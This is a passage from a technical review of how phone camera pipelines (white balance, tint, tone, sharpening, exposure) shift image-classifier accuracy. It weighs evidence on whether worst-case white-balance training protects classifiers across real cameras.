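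| Camera on the S25 Ultra | Difference from the S24 Ultra, raw colors | Difference from the S24 Ultra, standard color space | Gap from the neutral estimate | Gap after a learned shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 2.57 | 0.66 | 2.77 | 1.34 |
| Telephoto | 2.51 | 0.24 | 3.90 | 2.10 |
| Super-telephoto | 6.13 | 0.53 | 4.18 | 2.45 |

Once the researchers removed the differences between sensors by converting to CIE XYZ, the cameras agreed to within 0.7°. White balance therefore seems to account for very little of the difference between recent phones from one manufacturer. This result does not explain the large losses between older Galaxy phones in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, because those phones are from much earlier generations and may not have shared a style.

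The gap from the neutral estimate includes both Samsung's deliberate shift and C5's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues trained a network with only 539 parameters on S24 Ultra photographs to turn neutral estimates into Samsung's preferred ones. It removed 41% to 52% of the gap on the newer phone's cameras. The part it removed is probably mostly deliberate, because the shift carried over so well from one phone to the next, but the network may also have learned to correct consistent errors in C5.

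None of these studies gives comparable figures for competing brands, so we can't tell how much house styles add to the difference between, say, an iPhone and a Galaxy. The effect on a classifier is probably small either way. Most web photographs come from cameras with some house style, so training on them already exposes a network to shifts of a few degrees.

Neither Samsung study separates errors in color temperature from errors in tint, which lie off the Planckian locus. Both kinds can have the same angular error, because the angle measures an error's size but not its direction. If the true light is again (0.50, 1, 0.625), an estimate of (0.56, 1, 0.70) is wrong by 3.2°, as in the earlier example, but it turns white objects greenish, at (0.89, 1, 0.89), instead of bluish. Tint errors must occur in practice, because some lights, such as the purple LED among Zhao and colleagues' examples,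 are far from any black-body color. The frequency and usual size of tint errors remain unknown, which matters because the white-balance emulator and Planckian Jitter cover only color temperature.

### Differences that remain without color

A classifier can tell cameras apart even without color cues. In *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020) took 3,090 pictures of the undersides of shampoo bottles under controlled light, using five phones (Apple, Huawei, Samsung, Redmi and Vivo). They trained networks to identify the phone. ResNet-34 was right 99.9% of the time, and 99.2% of the time when they randomly changed hue, saturation, contrast and brightness during training. Networks trained on grayscale pictures did about as well as those trained with randomized color.

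Further tests narrowed down how the networks identified the phones. Networks given only a random 32-by-32-pixel square named the right phone 67% to 95% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing, so the clue must be in fine texture. Reducing the pictures to black-and-white masks of the printed dots lowered accuracy almost to guessing, which makes lens distortion an unlikely explanation. ResNet-34 trained on the left halves of the pictures was right 99.2% of the time on the right halves, so it was not relying on each sensor's fixed noise pattern, which varies across the sensor. Jackson and colleagues conclude that sharpening, compression or other processing in the phone is the most likely source, but do not consider this proven.

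*Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (2025) supports the idea that compression leaves a strong trace. Of three methods for telling four devices apart, a classifier based on JPEG artifacts did best, closely followed by one based on sensor noise. A network that learned its own features was right only 29% of the time, barely better than guessing. The contrast with the shampoo-bottle networks, which were pretrained on ImageNet, suggests that the result depends a good deal on training.

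A classifier can work well across phones even when their pictures are easy to tell apart. The original task in the shampoo-bottle study was to distinguish two manufacturers' bottles by tiny differences in the printing. ResNet-34 trained only on iPhone and Samsung pictures classified 95.7% of test pictures from all five phones correctly, compared with 97.4% when it trained on all five. But when one manufacturer's bottles appeared only in iPhone and Samsung training pictures and the other's only in Huawei and Redmi ones, accuracy fell to 50.5%, because the network had learned to recognize the phone instead of the printing. Color randomization would not have prevented this, since it left the phones almost as easy to recognize.

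Oala and colleagues measured the effect of texture processing alone. Their twelve fixed pipelines combined three demosaicing methods, two sharpening methods and two denoising methods, and left white balance and every other step unchanged. They trained a blood-cell classifier on each pipeline's output and tested it on the output of all twelve. Average accuracy was 0.82 when training and test pictures came from the same pipeline and 0.80 when they came from different ones. For the network that marks cars in drone pictures, intersection over union fell from 0.71 to 0.65.

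These losses are small, but one combination of processing steps harmed the blood-cell classifier much more than the others. For comparison, a standard robustness test that adds artificial noise, blur and similar distortions lowered accuracy to 0.55 and intersection over union to 0.49 at medium strength. The experiment supports the view that ordinary differences in texture processing usually lower a classifier's accuracy by a few points. It doesn't show whether texture or color matters more, because the researchers never varied white balance. Blood smears under a microscope lamp are also very different from typical phone pictures.

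### Exposure and the way researchers take the pictures

Accuracy falls much more when the exposure changes, as in ImageNet-ES, the set of photographs of a screen from *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*. One camera photographed 2,000 pictures at many exposure settings, and the researchers did not deliberately vary white balance. The table gives accuracy in percent on the test pictures. The last column uses the manual setting that turned out to work best, so it is optimistic.

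| Network | Original pictures | Average of 27 manual settings | Auto exposure | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 50.2 | 32.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 58.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 65.6 | 60.1 | 89.0 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 79.6 | 84.3 | 94.2 |

ResNet-50 lost more than half its accuracy under auto exposure, while DINOv2-g, a network with 1.1 billion parameters, lost about a tenth. At the best setting, all five networks came within about six points of their original accuracy. Most of the loss therefore came from exposure and the side effects of its settings, such as noise and blur. Switching the ceiling lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points under auto exposure. Surprisingly, auto exposure did worse than the average manual setting for three of the five networks, possibly because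 a bright screen in a dark room skewed the camera's light meter reading.

In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss with CLIP. It correctly classified 87.6% of the original pictures but only 49.0% of the auto-exposure photographs in ImageNet-ES and 37.7% of those in ImageNet-ES-Diverse, the later collection of 192,000 photographs. When a program chose the exposure settings for each scene, accuracy rose to 82.5% on ImageNet-ES and 61.1% on ImageNet-ES-Diverse.

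Some of these losses may come from the way researchers photographed the pictures. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers photographed 20 source pictures from ImageNet-ES-Diverse in four ways, varying print size and zoom. Larger prints and closer zoom both raised accuracy. In the original collection, a program that chooses exposure settings clearly beat auto exposure, averaged over 12 model configurations, but in all four new sets auto exposure was slightly ahead. The test is small, but it suggests caution about any accuracy figure obtained by photographing a screen or a print, including those of Cidon and Kim and their colleagues.

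### Other recent comparisons of cameras

Medical pictures avoid that problem because the camera photographs the real subject. *From Canon to Nikon* (2026) compares two makes of retinal camera, using classifiers built on a large network pretrained on retinal pictures. Changing the camera considerably lowered performance on some diseases and hardly affected others. Using a different type of classifier did not remove the difference. The two cameras also produced different shares of pictures of inadequate quality, so the loss reflects focus, lighting and similar problems as well as color. The effect of changing the camera depends on the features that a diagnosis requires, so a single figure for it would be misleading.

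Current phones are also poorly represented in the data. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tests deepfake detectors, programs that judge whether a picture is AI-generated, on one million real smartphone photographs. Its heavily processed photographs all come from phones released between 2018 and 2020, which mostly combined several exposures to reduce noise. Current high-end phones also generate texture, so the collection provides little evidence on whether heavy AI processing in their ISPs makes genuine photographs look artificial to a detector. The newest phone in either of the classifier experiments is the Galaxy S22 from 2022, so those experiments have the same limitation.

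## Does worst-case white-balance training cover real cameras?

Worst-case white-balance training covers only some of the differences between real cameras. It limits the damage from white-balance errors among the settings it searches. But phones also differ in tint, tone, sharpening, compression and lenses, and searching over color temperatures covers few of these differences. In tests with real phones, random color changes during training made classifiers somewhat more accurate and consistent. Nobody seems to have run such a test with worst-case training, so the case for it rests on a mathematical argument and related experiments.

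### What the worst case guarantees

The argument starts from the fact that an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Suppose a camera uses each setting t in the allowed set T with probability p(t). For any picture x with label y,

Σ_t p(t) L(θ; x_t, y) ≤ max over t in T of L(θ; x_t, y),

whatever the probabilities are. The camera here uses one setting per picture and does not blend renderings pixel by pixel.

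Suppose a classifier's loss on a picture is 0.2 at a neutral white-balance setting, 0.5 at an orange one and 1.1 at a blue one. A phone that uses these settings 70%, 20% and 10% of the time has an average loss of 0.35. If it used them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, the average would be 0.89. Neither average can exceed the worst loss, 1.1, so a developer who reduces the worst loss lowers this limit for both patterns of use without knowing how often the phone gets the white balance wrong.

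The bound also holds when the camera's choice of white balance depends on the picture, which matters because auto white balance fails mostly on particular scenes, such as a lawn that fills the frame. Random augmentation gives a weaker guarantee, because an average loss of 0.3 over ten settings can include a loss of 3.0 at one of them, and a phone might always choose that setting.

A cross-entropy loss below 0.69 means that the network gives the right label a probability above one half, so it chooses that label. If a picture's highest loss across the white-balance settings in the set is below 0.69, the network labels it correctly at all of them. But the developer can check this only on the pictures at hand, and a new photograph may have a higher loss.

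The bound also requires the real camera's picture to be in the set, and an emulated picture never matches a phone's exactly. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* defines a looser requirement, the necessary subset property. A set S(x) of altered versions of a picture x satisfies it for a real altered picture x̃, with error δ, if S(x) contains some x′ whose distance from x̃ is less than δ. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance, then

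L(θ; x̃, y) ≤ max over x′ in S(x) of L(θ; x′, y) + Kδ.

The extra term is small only if Kδ is small, and K can be large because tiny changes to an image sometimes change a network's output sharply. For example, the Galaxy S10 photographs of a water bottle received different labels although they were taken a second apart. δ may not be small either. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* reports an average error of 0.006 for its set of lighting changes. If this is a mean squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel is off by about 0.08, more than twice the usual limit for adversarial noise on CIFAR-10.

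### What a set of color temperatures contains

The table sorts the main differences between cameras by whether the emulator's color temperatures include them.

| Difference between cameras | In the set? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or cool cast | Mostly | Some casts are stronger than any in the set |
| Green or magenta tint | Only if the developer adds tint | Color temperature does not vary in this direction |
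| Color matrix | Partly | The emulator imitates an average of seven cameras |
| Photo-finishing style | Partly | The emulator has two styles |
| Local tone changes and mixed light | No | The emulator recolors the whole picture with one formula |
| Exposure, noise, sharpening, compression and lens blur | No | They change brightness or detail instead of color balance |

Even warm casts can fall outside the range that worst-case training covers. A phone that uses a 6500 K setting under a 2850 K bulb makes an error of about 197 mireds towards orange, while the emulator's limit is about 67 mireds for a scene lit at 5000 K.

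Many real errors combine a warm or cool cast with a tint. For example, a camera might make red 5% and blue 22% too weak relative to green. If a change of color temperature raises red and lowers blue by about the same factor, this error splits into a warm cast, with red about 10% too strong and blue about 10% too weak, and a green tint, with both about 14% too weak. Training on color temperatures prepares the network for the warm cast but never produces the green tint, because red and blue change in opposite directions along the Planckian locus.

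Color matrices can differ without causing any color cast. If one phone's matrix gives stronger colors than another's, gray objects look the same on both, but a red car looks redder on the first phone, an effect no white-balance setting has.

Photo-finishing also changes the strength of a cast. Suppose a white-balance error gives a gray surface a blue value of 0.55 and a red value of 0.45. The tone curve from the first section widens the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.15. A phone with a flatter curve would turn the same error into a weaker cast. A search that varies the gains but keeps one tone curve therefore misses some casts that other phones produce.

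Many differences arise before white balance. Zhang, Dong and Heide (2021), in *All You Need is RAW*, describe one sensor reading as

I = b + n_q + κ · min(e_s, n_d + n_I + e),

where e is the number of electrons that the light releases, n_d and n_I are electrons from noise and from the sensor's warmth, e_s is the most electrons a pixel can hold, κ is the sensor's amplification, n_q is a small rounding error and b is the black level. The lens has already blurred the light by this point. White balance cannot restore blurred detail or highlights that exceeded e_s, and it multiplies the noise along with the signal. In the daylight and bulb examples from the previous section, the correct blue gains are 1.6 and 2.5, so the same blue noise ends up 56% stronger under the bulb. An emulator that adds a cast to a clean photograph leaves out this effect.

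### Random color changes on real phones

Kim and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose on another phone, and also tried to reduce the loss. They used federated learning, in which many phones train a shared model and send back changes to its weights but not their pictures. During training, they multiplied the red, green and blue values of each picture by random gains r₁, r₂ and r₃, and then raised every value to a random power γ, which changes the tone. They drew all four numbers independently and uniformly from the range 1 − d to 1 + d. With d = 0.3, a value of 0.50 becomes 0.62 at the lowest power and 0.41 at the highest.

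The next table gives the results for MobileNetV3-small, a network designed for phones, trained on the pictures from nine phone models. The worst-phone score measures how well the network performs on an unfamiliar phone. Variance measures how much accuracy differs between phones.

| Training method | Worst phone (%) | Average (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 61.17 | 64.01 | 8.63 |
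| With random gains and powers | 63.83 | 66.81 | 2.58 |
| With random gains and powers, and averaged weights | 64.50 | 66.29 | 2.74 |
| Both, used selectively (HeteroSwitch) | 64.71 | 67.38 | 1.77 |

Weight averaging means the phone averages the model's weights over the course of training. HeteroSwitch changes pictures only on phones whose data the shared model already handles better than usual, to avoid adding difficulty where the model is still learning.

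Random gains and powers raised accuracy by 2.7 points on the worst phone and by 2.8 on average. The standard deviation between phones fell from 2.9 to 1.6 points. This is good evidence that varying color and tone helps across cameras. But Kim and colleagues did not test the gains and the powers separately, so the improvement may come mostly from tone. The three independent gains can also produce green and magenta tints, which a set of color temperatures does not contain. The changes were random, so the experiment did not test whether searching for the worst one helps.

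The benefit was smaller or mixed in other tests. On FLAIR, a collection of users' own photographs from more than a thousand device types, HeteroSwitch raised average precision only from 47.72% to 47.80% and lowered the variance by 6.3%. With ShuffleNet, another small network, HeteroSwitch raised accuracy on the worst phone by half a percentage point but lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 64.8%.

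Cidon and colleagues tried to make a network give the same answer on two phones. They fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on pictures from the Galaxy S10 and added a penalty for reacting differently to two versions of a picture:

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α · L_s(x, x′).

Here L₀ is the usual loss, x′ is the second version of the picture x, and α sets the strength of the penalty L_s. They tried two penalties. One is the distance between the features that the network passes to its last layer for x and x′. The other compares the probabilities P that the network gives each label j:

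L_s = Σ_j P(j | x) · log( P(j | x) / P(j | x′) ).

With two labels, the penalty is 0.19 when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 for x and 0.5 and 0.5 for x′. It is zero when x and x′ have identical probabilities.

The table shows how often, as a percentage, the network was right on the Galaxy's picture and wrong on the iPhone's, or the reverse.

| Second version of each picture | Penalty on features | Penalty on probabilities |
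|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22 | 6.62 |
| Random pixel noise | 5.12 | 4.82 |
| Random hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and JPEG quality | 5.12 | 4.52 |
| One of ten iPhone pictures of the same class | 4.22 | 5.72 |
| The iPhone's picture of the same object | 3.91 | 6.32 |

Cidon and colleagues report that disagreement between phones fell by about 75%. This seems to compare their best result, 3.91% on two phones, with the 14 to 17% they measured across five phones before fine-tuning. The comparison is generous, because two phones have fewer chances to disagree than five and ordinary fine-tuning had already lowered disagreement to about 7%. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, the iPhone pictures reduced disagreement by up to 46%, and the random color and compression changes reduced it by 29 to 32%.

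Random pixel noise did almost as well as simulated ISP changes. The percentages in the table rise in steps of about 0.3 points, which suggests that the test set had only about 330 images. If so, the ISP changes beat noise by one image with one penalty and tied with the other. Much of the gain may therefore come from training the network to give consistent answers under any change, rather than from covering the differences between phones.

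### Whether robustness to artificial changes carries over

The ImageNet-ES study tested whether ordinary augmentation helps with real captures. ImageNet-ES is a set of photographs of a screen, taken at many exposure settings. The study fine-tuned ResNet-50 with several kinds of augmentation and measured its accuracy on matching subsets of ImageNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES. Basic augmentation consists of color jitter and two other simple color changes. Advanced augmentation adds AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through altered neural networks.

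| Fine-tuning pictures | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (artificial distortions) | ImageNet-ES (real captures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Plus basic augmentation | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Plus basic and advanced augmentation | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Half replaced by real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| Half real captures, plus basic and advanced augmentation | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

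In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, advanced augmentation raised accuracy on artificial distortions by 6.4 points but slightly lowered it on real captures. Training on real captures raised accuracy on other real captures by 6.2 points, though this comparison favors the real captures because the training and test pictures came from the same testbed. The experiment shows that a large gain on artificial changes can disappear with a real camera. None of the captures deliberately varied white balance, so it does not show how well training on emulated color casts would carry over to real ones.

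Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, which included artificial distortions and new collections of unaltered photographs. More accurate networks usually do better on every test, so the researchers calculated effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what a network's ordinary accuracy predicts:

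ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the changed one, and β is a trend fitted to networks without special robustness training. If networks with 80% on the standard test typically reach 68% on the changed one, a network with 80% on the standard test and 70% on the changed one has an effective robustness of 2 points.

Effective robustness to artificial image changes hardly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected copy of the ImageNet test set. The correlation was 0.24 for distortions such as noise and blur, and −0.05 for adversarial noise. Only training on much larger and more varied datasets helped on several kinds of new photographs, and it helped only slightly. In the best case, it narrowed the accuracy gap on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

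These results are evidence against the idea that robustness to artificial changes carries over to all real ones. They are weaker evidence against the coverage argument, which is only that training protects against changes like those in the training set. Taori and colleagues note that a specific artificial change may still predict a specific real one, and they found some exceptions to the general pattern. For example, AugMix and DeepAugment together gave 11.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. None of their tests isolates a change of camera, and the models date from 2020 or earlier.

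A later study, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025), gives a more favorable picture. It tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and compared their scores under 15 artificial distortions with their scores on real photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow. The correlation was 0.759 for the average score over the distortions, and slightly higher when each network's lowest score was used instead. This supports the use of worst-case scores in testing. But the study did not adjust for ordinary accuracy, so part of the correlation may arise because better networks score higher on both tests.

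The agreement also depended on the type of change. Results on artificial snow correlated well with results on real snow (0.867), but the correlation was only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 between artificial brightness changes and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted results in real fog better (0.680) than artificial fog did. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) also reports strong agreement for snow and weak agreement for brightness and fog. Visual resemblance is therefore a poor guide to whether an artificial change can stand in for a real one, and the same caution applies to emulated color casts.

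### Whether one camera's worst case is another's

Worst-case training on one simulated ISP helps with other cameras only if roughly the same settings are harmful on all of them. No published work seems to have tested this for white balance, but *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* tested whether harmful pixel patterns carry over between ISPs. The researchers photographed 1,000 ImageNet pictures on a monitor and added small patterns to the raw images, designed to make a ResNet-101 give a chosen wrong label. They then processed the images with two hardware ISPs, the ARM Mali C71 and the Movidius Myriad 2, and two simple software ones.

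Patterns designed for one hardware ISP produced the chosen label about 94% of the time on that ISP, but they caused a mistake on the other hardware ISP only 28% of the time in one direction and 34% in the other. The two software ISPs differ only in one noise-reducing filter, yet 94% of the patterns that were harmful on the first also caused mistakes on the second in one direction, and 40% did in the reverse direction. So the worst pattern for one ISP often does little harm on another, even with the same classifier.

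A worst-case white-balance setting probably carries over to other cameras better than a worst-case pixel pattern does. A pattern has a separate value for every pixel, so it can depend on small quirks of one image signal processor, whereas a white-balance setting has only one or two numbers and changes the whole picture. A strong blue cast would probably harm a classifier on any phone, but the exact setting that harms it most could differ because each camera has its own color filters, color matrices and tone curve.

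The same paper also shows that a defense can fail when a camera changes the size of a disturbance. The researchers attacked a network that others had trained to resist noise of up to 16/255, using patterns that stayed within this limit on the monitor. The lens and ISP amplified the patterns beyond it, and the attack succeeded up to 58.2% of the time, compared with a reported 26.6% without a camera. Similarly, a phone with a steeper tone curve could turn an ordinary white-balance error into a stronger cast than any in training.

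### The benefits and costs of a wider set

A developer can cover more cameras by adding tint, tone, noise and other changes to the set used in training. *RAW-Adapter* multiplies the channels of raw images by random numbers, varies their brightness, and adds blur and noise with a standard deviation of up to a tenth of the full range. This covers several of the differences that color temperature leaves out, but *RAW-Adapter* samples the changes at random instead of searching for the worst combination.

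Some evidence suggests that worst-case training also helps against changes it did not cover. In another experiment from *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, researchers trained a network to imitate and blend 12 distortions of CIFAR-10 pictures, including blur and weather effects, then trained a classifier against the worst of these imitations. On three kinds of distortion absent from training, the classifier was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 68.1% after ordinary training and 85.0% after training directly on the 12 distortions. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* reports that training on harmful lighting generated by a graphics program made a classifier more robust on real photographs. The gain on STL in Volpi and Murino's tests is further evidence.

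But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, training on random samples from the same imitations gave 89.6%, so almost all of the gain came from the variety of the imitations. The lighting experiment, in which a network labels the material at each pixel, gave a similar result. On real photographs under varied light, accuracy was 37.2% after training under one fixed light, 41.5% after training on random samples from the learned lighting set and 41.7% after worst-case training on that set. Training directly on real photographs under different lights reached 45.2%.

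Under the most harmful lighting, worst-case training reached 35.4% accuracy, compared with 24.7% for training on random samples. A developer who mainly cares about average accuracy across phones still has little reason to expect more from a worst-case search than from training on random samples. The search is more useful if some phones or scenes regularly produce harmful settings and the set it searches includes them.

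Protection against changes outside the set is much less certain. In their work on raw images, Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training overfits to the attacks used in training and generalizes poorly to others. They are writing about small pixel changes, which can take far more forms than a color cast, so the problem may be milder for white balance. A wider set would reduce it further, but the search would need more computation and be more likely to pick combinations that no camera produces. Pictures from a few real phones can help a developer choose the set's limits. In the test by Cidon and colleagues, ten iPhone pictures per class were enough to help.
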